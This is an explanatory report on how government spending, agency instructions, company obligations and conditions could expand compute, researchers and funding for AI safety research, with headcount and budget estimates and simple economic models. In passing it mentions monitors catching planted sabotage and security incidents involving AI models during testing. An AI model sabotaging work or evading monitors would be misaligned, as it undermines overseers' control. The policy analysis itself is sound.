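# How far government mandates can expand compute, talent and funding for AI safety research

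## What governments can mandate, and what it means for resources to be fixed

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and safeguards against misuse. The work is done by AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They all need researchers, money and compute (the processing power for training, running and studying AI systems).

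A government mandate is a binding decision that directs resources by spending public money, instructing an agency or requiring companies to act. How much safety research a mandate adds depends on whether the supply of people, money and compute can grow in response, or whether these resources can only be moved from other work.

### What a safety project needs

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of tools for looking inside Gemma 3, the company's family of openly available language models. A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. To interpret them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Some features match things a person can name, such as one in Gemma 3 that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

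The team trained such tools for every layer of models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It stored about 110 petabytes of data, and the tools have over 1 trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. The work required chips, storage, a team that knew how to correct flaws in the previous version of the tools, and an employer willing to pay for all of it.

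University researchers often have the skill for such a study but lack the computers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform for inspecting the internal computations of large models. NSF called this "a capability currently unavailable in academia". According to the platform's website, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can use models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, 15 times the size of the largest Gemma 3, without hosting a copy themselves. The grant probably understates the public contribution. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the project also uses a public supercomputer and NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing.

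### Work that could count as safety or capability research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which an outsider can rarely observe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lists this technique among the ways to make a model less toxic and less willing to assist with misconduct. It also makes a model better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. An official adding up a company's safety spending could therefore defend counting all of the money spent on this technique or none of it.

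Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also advance capabilities, while others need advanced capabilities to work.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) judges work by its results, counting it as a safety improvement only if it raises safety relative to general capabilities, not just alongside them. *Safetywashing* (2024) builds on this idea by proposing that anyone who introduces a new safety test should publish how closely scores on it track general capability. If every stronger model also scores better on a "safety" test, a rising score is weak evidence that anyone did safety research. Governments would find it difficult to budget this way because they have to classify work before its results are known.

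### Four kinds of mandate

**Public spending** increases funding directly, but it adds researchers and compute only if recipients can find people to hire and compute to buy. The amounts don't have to be large. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked respondents to call an area tractable if $10 million over two years would substantially improve it. It also recommends larger and longer public investment in areas that experts rate as important but hard to advance, such as the security of the AI supply chain.

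A government can **instruct its agencies** to redirect staff, machines and budgets that the state already controls. For example, a ministry might tell a national laboratory to reserve supercomputer hours for safety work. This can be quick because it may need no new appropriation, but it leaves fewer hours for other users.

**Obligations on companies** can redirect researchers and compute at AI developers, which are outside any public budget. A rule can set an input, such as a minimum safety compute share (the fraction of a developer's compute used for safety research), or require a level of safety and let the company choose how to reach it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a less direct obligation, compulsory insurance for AI developers. If the insurer were a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders, developers would in effect have to join a shared venture in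 safety research.

**Conditions attached to subsidies, procurement or permits** lead a company to redirect its own resources in exchange for something it wants. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and others would file plans for responding to specified emergencies. The quality of a company's plan could affect its access to public compute or its eligibility for government contracts. Companies can decline, so the effect of a condition depends on how much they value what the government offers.

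### Two senses of "fixed"

A resource can be fixed in the short term but grow over a longer period. Only people who already know how can lead a project like Gemma Scope 2 this month. Over five years, universities can train more of them, and physicists or software engineers can change fields. Economists measure how supply responds to price or pay by its elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when price or pay rises by one percent. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent higher pay attracts 1 percent more safety researchers within a year and 10 percent more within five. The elasticity is then 0.1 over one year and 1 over five. At 0.1, most of the extra money goes to paying the same people more.

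A resource can also be fixed in total and still be reallocated. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer with a committed stock of compute. Initially, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. The regulator cannot increase the total, but it can double safety compute by taking a combined five percentage points from the other two uses.

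In practice the stock also grows. Gan assumes that the developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year, with no change of policy. A government that took office at the start of those six months could point to a doubling that it did not cause.

How freely compute can move between uses depends partly on engineering. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that poorly suits its needs if those needs change.

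### New supply, reallocation and relabelling

An announced increase in safety research can come from three sources. New supply consists of resources that would not have existed without the mandate. Reallocation moves existing money, people or compute into safety research from another use. Relabelling means calling existing work safety research without changing it.

A hypothetical country has 10,000 chips for AI work and uses 1,000 of them for safety research. A year later, its government reports using 1,500 for safety research, a 50 percent increase. The table shows three ways it could have arrived at that figure.

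| | Chips in the country | Reported as safety research | Actually doing safety research | Doing other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| After new supply | 10,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| After reallocation | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| After relabelling | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

In the relabelling row, 500 chips were already running human-feedback training for a commercial product, and the company now lists that training under safety. A real programme would probably combine all three. If it had 200 new chips, 200 reallocated and 100 relabelled, the government would still report 1,500 chips, but safety research would have 1,400.

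An evaluator wants to know the programme's additionality, which is the part of its resources that safety research would not have received anyway. In this example, relabelling adds nothing, while new supply and reallocation each add 500 chips, provided nobody would have bought or moved those chips without the programme.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary. If chip factories are already running at capacity, the 500 "new" chips come out of another buyer's order, so the country's new supply is only a reallocation of the world's chips. Similarly, a new appropriation adds money to safety research, but that money comes from taxpayers, lenders or another programme.

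Relabelling can happen in good faith. *Safetywashing* describes how people tend to treat work as safety-relevant by default when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Companies may also relabel work for public relations, for example by reporting a safety metric that rises with capability and presenting the rise as progress on safety. A mandate that allocates funding or sets quotas according to the label gives people another reason to stretch it.

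### Scarcity or low priority

One view is that shortages of experts, chips and good research questions limit how much a government can expand safety research by making it a priority. An experienced research lead takes years to train. Few factories make the most advanced chips, and new ones take years to build. Even a group with plenty of experts and chips may not know which experiments would reduce the danger. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money or compute it can use well in a given time. Beyond that point, a crash programme bids up salaries, funds weaker projects and moves the best researchers from research into supervision.

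Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a sense of how much hangs on whether money still buys results. His model covers spending of any kind to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It is best to spend nothing when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a full year of national income would remove, T is the number of years available for spending, and W is the amount people would pay to eliminate the avoidable risk, as a multiple of annual income. Jones's baseline values are ξ = 0.5, T = 10 and W = 0.6. Their product is 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best level would be zero.

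Nobody has measured ξ, so Jones drew it and the other uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, 10 million times. Optimal spending was zero in about 33 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. He concludes that society is very likely underinvesting. The model therefore supports the scarcity view only if extra effort achieves very little or the risk is very small.

The opposing view is that present resources reflect low priority rather than a natural limit. Students train for jobs that exist, chips go to whoever pays, and research questions multiply when more people look for them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the underinvestment "colossal", with spending close to zero percent of world output and tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research budget. Low spending alone does not prove this view, since a field can also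 be small because there is little useful work to do in it. The Northeastern platform is better evidence, though it is only one case. A funder paid for a shared machine that let academics look inside the largest models, which had seemed beyond what universities could do.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because each can be right over a different period. Someone with a six-month deadline has to work mainly with the people and chips that already exist, while five years leaves time to add more. The real disagreement is over how quickly supply responds to money and how good the added research would be. Whether leaders would have the political will to accept the cost is a separate dispute.

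### Why the market may fund too little safety research

If low priority is the explanation, economists have a standard account of what might cause it. Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a possible public good, something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $3 million. Together they would save $30 million, but no single company will pay for it, and each does best if another company pays. Countries have the same incentive to free-ride, although Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state may gain enough from safety to pay for it whatever others do.

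The benefits also extend beyond the ten companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that incentives to prevent harm weaken when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to create intimate images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies the argument most firmly to exploratory research, where the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. Governments usually justify public research grants on the same grounds.

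Others reply that developers also profit from reliable systems. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), observes that a risky release can damage users' trust and a company's reputation, so companies may have more incentive to prioritize safety than short-term competition suggests. It also notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so both sides were arguing largely from theory and evidence from other industries.

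In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots. Accidents cost the firms money, and both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. Competition leads the firms to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

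The provider is in a weaker position, since its safety training benefits every firm and it recovers only part of the gain through its fees. When the firms pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider collects this much safety data:

n = (φ × m × ρ × λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

In this formula, φ is the provider's bargaining power (between 0 and 1), m is the number of firms, and ρ (also between 0 and 1) is how well the provider's data transfers to the firms' tasks. A unit of data costs a firm λ and the provider λₚ. Removing φ from the formula gives the amount of data that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider collects a quarter of that amount.

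A subsidy to the provider can narrow the gap at public expense. Fines and minimum safety levels can raise investment without a subsidy, but they cut profits, and a strict enough rule could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Companies already have a reason to pay to prevent everyday failures, so a mandate may fund work they would have done anyway. They have much less commercial reason to fund exploratory research that mostly benefits others, or work to prevent harms too large for any company to compensate.

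## Measuring present resources and finding the scarce one

How much a mandate should add depends on what safety research already has. Most of the figures come from job profiles, lists of grants and a few company disclosures, and they vary a lot with the definition of safety work.

### People

The most detailed public count of the field, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, and 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, with about 490. The total is roughly 1,100, but only the first group mainly does AI safety research.

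The compiler searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. Some errors inflate the total, such as listing Apart Research twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. Others lower it, such as listing 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member put the technical staff at about 18. The count also includes few Chinese groups and omits academics who study the reliability of models without calling their work AI safety, and these omissions are probably a larger problem than the errors in individual entries.

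A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical staff and 100 others. Comparing the two totals overstates growth, because the newer count includes people who were already in the field in 2022 but were missed then. A curve fitted to the revised figures for 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year. At that rate, 620 people would have grown to about 750 by September 2026.

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a March 2026 estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

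The 2025 count included only 85 technical safety researchers across the first three of these companies. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but the definitions matter more. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on preventing harm to users' mental health, along with temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low and declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams. That may well be true, but a company relabelling ordinary product work would say the same, and outsiders can't tell the difference without a job-by-job list.

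Replacing the 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical count from 620 to about 900. For planning purposes, the field has roughly 600 to 1,000 identifiable technical researchers, plus an unknown number in universities and on product teams.

### Money

Philanthropic spending is the best documented. Donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

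80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at over $400 million, a figure Coefficient supplied privately. That is at least $50 million more than Coefficient's own total, probably because that total covers only the three areas it names and leaves out the policy work Coefficient also funds.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the other philanthropic funders. Its entries add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less certain. It includes $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an estimate made by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate, and the foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice, when Coefficient grants it and when the recipient passes it on.

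These totals also overstate what researchers can spend in a given year, because funders often commit several years' money at once. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Counting both grants entirely as 2026 research spending would overstate that year's total by tens of millions of dollars.

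Government spending is harder to add up because it is spread over testing institutes, research grants and shared computing. In the 2025 headcount, AISI, CAISI, the European AI Office and ARIA (a British research-funding agency) account for about 135 of the 1,100 people, or one in eight. At an assumed $300,000 per person, their staff cost about $40 million a year, excluding grants and compute. A US draft bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI alone, more than twice that estimate.

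Companies probably spend more on safety than governments and philanthropists combined, but this depends almost entirely on how much compute they devote to it.

### The safety compute share

Anthropic has made the most useful disclosure of any developer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

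Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes the same disclosure differently, as 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". The 12 percent is probably a mix-up, because EconoTimes gives that figure as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research on any subject. The distinction between total computing resources and research compute also matters, because research compute excludes the chips that serve customers.

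It is uncertain how much of Anthropic's compute this measure excludes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that research and customers each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If Anthropic's split were similar, safety would take about 3 percent of its total compute. Gan's model starts from 5 percent of total compute, which would then be somewhat high.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If safety compute accounts for three percent of that, it costs $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. That may be about as much as the field's largest philanthropic funder expects to commit in all of 2026. The other 94 percent of Anthropic's research compute would cost nearly $19 billion a year, most of it presumably for capability research. These estimates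 rely on one week's share, another company's split and Anthropic's own view of what counts as safety, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

OpenAI's case shows how much a measure of safety compute depends on what it counts. In 2023 the company promised to use 20 percent of its computing power for safety research, but it dissolved the team in charge within a year, as Mint recounts. In August 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar figure for the extra compute that OpenAI needs to monitor its models. Monitoring may prevent a great deal of harm, but it is an operational safeguard and produces little research by itself. A company that counted it could report a much larger safety compute share without running any new experiments.

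Better figures would require more detailed records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, so that someone can sort the log into capability research and everything else. A simpler substitute is to look at what companies publish. The analysis *how much of ai labs research is safety* uses a language model to estimate, from the titles of companies' research outputs, whether each one concerns safety. This gives some indication of companies' priorities, but a title doesn't show whether a study took two people a week or fifty people a year, and companies differ in how much of their work they publish.

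### How people and compute combine

The input that matters is the binding constraint, the one whose increase would currently raise research output most. The counts don't show which input this is, because a field with 700 researchers might be very short of chips or have more than it can use.

Economists often describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that people and compute replace each other equally easily at every scale:

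Y = (0.5 L^r + 0.5 K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the amount of research produced, L is the number of researchers and K is the amount of compute. All three are multiples of today's level, so they currently equal 1. The two 0.5 weights make people and compute equally important at the start. The exponent r, which can't exceed 1, describes how well one input can substitute for the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), the percentage by which the ratio of compute to people rises when compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to people.

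Suppose a government increases compute tenfold and the number of researchers stays the same, so K = 10 and L = 1. If people and compute substitute poorly, with r = −1, then

Y = (0.5 + 0.5/10)^(−1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

In the middle case, r is close to 0. The formula is undefined at 0, but as r approaches 0 it becomes Y = √(L × K), which gives √10, or about 3.2. If L and K substitute well for each other, with r = 0.5, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. The table adds two more policies.

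| Output as a multiple of today's | Compute × 10 | Compute × 100 | Compute × 10 and people × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes (r = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Middle case (r near 0) | 3.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Good substitutes (r = 0.5) | 4.3 | 30 | 5.2 |

In the first row, extra compute can at most double output, because there aren't enough people to design the experiments and read the results. Once compute has risen tenfold, doubling the number of researchers adds 83 percent to output in that row, but only 21 percent in the bottom row.

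The weights and the three values of r are illustrative. Real values surely differ between kinds of research. A mathematician working on a proof needs few chips and wouldn't gain much from a thousand times as many, while a project like Gemma Scope 2 needs both plenty of chips and an experienced team. If AI systems learn to do more of the research, compute will become a better substitute for people and r will rise.

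In the model, the scarce resource can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, while the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 21 percent. Suppose K follows that spending because the company keeps a constant share for safety, and L grows with the field. At the start, one percent more of either resource would raise output by the same amount. After one year with r = −1, one percent more researchers would raise output by 0.77 percent, and one percent more compute by only 0.23 percent. For a university group whose compute doesn't grow, chips could remain the constraint throughout. A national programme may therefore need to send compute to universities and people to companies, even if the country as a whole appears to lack only one of them.

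Which input to buy also depends on prices. At today's levels, a one percent increase in either researchers or compute raises research output by half a percent. If the increase in researchers cost $4 million a year and the increase in compute cost $2 million, compute would be the better purchase, because each dollar would buy twice as much research.

### Signs of each shortage

Nobody can observe r directly, so a planner has to rely on signs from inside laboratories, training programmes and foundations. Each sign has at least one possible explanation other than scarcity.

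| Scarce input | What a planner would see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders refuse applications that their own reviewers consider worth funding | Better proposals arrived in the same round |
| Researchers | Posts stay open for months although pay matches other AI jobs | The employer has an unusually high bar |
| Mentors | Training programmes turn away strong applicants for want of supervisors | Applicants lack one specific skill |
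| Compute | Experiments queue for chips, or groups shrink them to fit | Free access attracts low-value jobs |
| Access to frontier models | Groups with money and chips can't study the newest systems in enough depth | An openly available model would answer the question equally well |
| Grant reviewers | Funds sit unspent while applications wait | Reviewers doubt that the applications are good enough |

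Refused applications are probably the easiest sign of scarcity to misread. Coefficient Giving expects to keep declining many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A government would need to compare the refused projects with the weakest funded ones. A bigger budget would buy more research of the same quality if the two groups are similar, but mostly worse research if the refused projects are clearly weaker.

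Vacancy counts can also mislead. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* cautions that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or could have only just started. How long a post stays open is more informative than the number of posts, and researchers can track this at two of the main employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, using Epoch's daily archive of their postings. The archive doesn't show whether candidates turned down offers or never applied.

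A lack of access to models is easy to confuse with a shortage of compute. A university group may have a cluster of chips and still be unable to examine the inside of a company's newest model, because the company keeps the parameters secret. More chips would not solve this problem, but an agreement with the developer might, and it could cost the government very little.

A small trial would provide stronger evidence than any of these signs. A funder could take sixty groups and randomly offer a third of them extra chips, a third money for an experienced hire and a third nothing, then ask outside reviewers to compare their work after a year. This would test whether the resources researchers say they need improve their work, though it wouldn't measure what happens when a whole country expands its research at once and pay rises for everyone.

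### What funders and employers report

Coefficient's staff say they are limited more by a shortage of grantmakers than by money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker (someone who finds, assesses and sometimes helps create the projects that a foundation funds) would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually stays unspent for another year. The foundation had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff had time to recruit founders for projects that nobody had proposed.

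Estimates from 2026 put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. At Muehlhauser's rates, distributing another $1 billion a year would require 10 to 33 more. A government that appropriated that much would also need more grantmakers, unless it gave the money to a few large institutions and let them decide what to fund.

These statements warrant a little skepticism. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs. 80,000 Hours repeats the claim and says it has heard the same from other major funders, but it gets most of its money from Coefficient.

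A reader who had evaluated grants for another fund raised a good objection with Muehlhauser. The reader said he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo. If good groups still lack money, it is hard to see how the shortage could be of people to hand it out.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, to avoid depending on one donor. Its next project may be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it may be waiting for someone to review its request. The last two are shortages of reviewers, but the first is a shortage of money from other funders, and the second depends on where Coefficient sets its standard. The reader's organisations could have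 used the $10 million in any of these cases.

Another Coefficient Giving publication, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, supports him in part. It says that total funding for the field is still too low, and that the foundation can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants made by its main backer, Good Ventures. So a new public funder could probably find good projects quickly by starting with those that Coefficient knows about but won't or can't fund, though finding more after that would be harder.

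Among researchers, the main shortage is of experience. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that fellowships would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, around three times the estimated number of technical researchers at safety organisations. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Employers still struggle to fill posts because they have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they want recruits who can already work alone. L in the production function doesn't capture this, since it counts a hundred graduates the same as a hundred research leads, even though the graduates might produce little until someone had time to guide them.

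Some groups lack more ordinary skills. The same review found that organisations had great difficulty hiring experienced heads of operations, who manage finances, recruitment and contracts. An institute with money for twenty more researchers can't use it well if nobody can run the hiring.

There is less published evidence on compute. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages its grantees to plan for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. This suggests that some of them had been economising on chips, but also that money could solve the problem, at least for groups of their size. Overall, the foundation judges that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them".

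Some advocates question whether research is the bottleneck at all, arguing that developers don't apply the safety methods they already have. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave its best-rated developer 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among its competitors would score 59 percent. If the ratings are roughly right, companies could reduce risk considerably without any new discovery, and extra research would do little until a rule or a customer made them use it. The remaining 41 points would still require measures that no developer has yet put into practice.

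### When good questions run short

Adding money, people or compute assumes there is something worth doing with them. A research question is well posed if researchers can say in advance what result would answer it and what someone would do differently afterwards. One example is whether a particular monitor catches 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts while flagging fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions. It is more important to know how people can ensure that a system far more capable than they are shares their aims, but it isn't clear which experiment to run first.

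We can add this limit to the production function with one more quantity. Let Q be the amount of research that today's good questions can support, measured, like Y, as a multiple of the present level. Useful output is then the smaller of Y and Q. If Q is 1.5, a tenfold rise in compute yields 1.5 times today's useful output in all three cases in the table, because even the lowest value of Y, 1.8, exceeds Q. It no longer matters how well people and compute substitute for each other.

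A shortage of research questions would therefore make extra funding, talent and compute all less useful. Extra funding would go to close variants of existing studies or to projects whose results would change nobody's decision. New researchers would need someone to give them a problem, and would mostly get small extensions of their supervisor's work. Extra compute would go to larger versions of the same experiments. Spending, headcount and publications would all rise, so an official watching only those figures would think the programme was succeeding.

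Near-term work probably doesn't face a severe shortage of this kind now. Muehlhauser mentions dozens of projects that he thinks someone should start, including better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and to verify agreements about AI. He says that good applications for many of the critical gaps never arrived, which suggests that founders are scarcer than ideas. However, some of his examples, such as a public scorecard for AI companies or more specialised auditors, are services rather than research. Even if these services can use more money and people, that doesn't show that work on the deeper scientific problems can too.

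The worry is strongest for those deeper problems. *Expert Survey* distinguishes important areas from tractable ones, which matters here because money alone can't make a vague problem tractable. Funders have begun to pay for work that defines such problems more precisely. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for rigorous alignment research. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The second decision took 12 days from the first conversation. Results will take much longer, and it is quite possible that mathematics can't solve some of these problems.

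Research questions multiply as a field grows, because a failed experiment often suggests the next one. But the people best able to turn a vague worry into a testable question are usually the senior researchers who also supervise beginners, review grant applications and advise governments. A programme that doubles the number of trainees in its first year could leave these researchers with less time to develop questions for the trainees to work on.

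## Raising public money for safety research

After politicians promise money, legislators have to provide it, an agency has to choose whom to fund, and the recipients have to hire people before any research begins.

### From political decision to research

The US Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It passes an authorisation, which sets up the programme and suggests how much to spend on it, and an appropriation, which provides the money. The two amounts can be far apart. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, reports that Congress authorised $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) for fiscal year 2027. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion for 2026, less than half that amount.

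The fiscal year begins on October 1, often before Congress has agreed on a budget. The President signed the 2026 act for the science agencies on January 23, almost four months late, according to fedbudgetguy's list of dates in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Agencies then had 45 days to submit spending plans, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* explains.

Until an appropriation passes, Congress usually keeps agencies open with a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding, which delays any planned increase. In March 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. According to a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), Congress instead extended the 2024 funding structure through September 2025.

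Budgets for 2027 are stuck in the same way. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by November 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The current stopgap expires on December 11, and the White House is preparing for another that would last until March 31, as Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports. Congress can grant exceptions for urgent programmes, but CAISI would compete for attention with submarines and missile defence.

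Money can also sit unused in an agency's account. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* describes a $10 million federal investment in NIST's AI testing that began in July 2024. By April 2026 the fund had transferred all of it, but NIST had committed only $6.2 million to particular expenses. The fund lists no schedule delay, so NIST may have planned to spend it at this pace. Even so, the amount transferred would have overstated the work under way.

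Grant programmes add a call for proposals, expert review and a contract with each recipient. The call can be short. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy announced $293 million for AI in science, with applications due by April 28 (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Review and contracting usually take longer, and since August 2025 an executive order has also required senior appointees to review discretionary awards.

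The table estimates how long a new grant programme would take if it went through the ordinary US budget process.

| Step | Months | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agency includes the programme in its budget request and waits for the fiscal year to begin | 15 | In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for the year that begins in October 2027 |
| Congress passes the appropriation late | 4 | The delay in 2026 |
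| Agency submits a spending plan | 1.5 | The deadline in the 2026 act |
| Agency calls for proposals, reviews them and makes awards | 7 | The first round of AISI's Alignment Project, described below |
| Recipients hire staff | 6 | Assumption |

The total is 33.5 months, or nearly three years, before the new staff start work. The estimate for the first step comes from *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). Congress can shorten that step by adding money the agency never requested. A funder with an existing budget can skip the first three steps, but the last two would still take about 13 months.

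Some money never reaches researchers. Part of a university grant pays for buildings and administration. A President can also ask Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires while Congress considers the request, a tactic called a pocket rescission. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects the Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees from January to insist on limiting this tactic.

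### Britain's AISI and the US CAISI

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually get its budget through Parliament. It also sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, which makes it easier to promise a research institute steady funding.

The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint. At that rate, the money would last a little over three and a half years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. If AISI spent the extra money evenly, its annual budget would rise to about £106 million for three years or about £96 million for four.

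The headline figure for the whole package is much larger. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry group techUK, puts funding for AI security at more than £415 million, of which AISI's share is about 29 percent. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a national "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. These programmes may protect people from misuse of AI, but much of their work is defence against hackers and disease rather than research into making AI systems safer.

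CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times as much.

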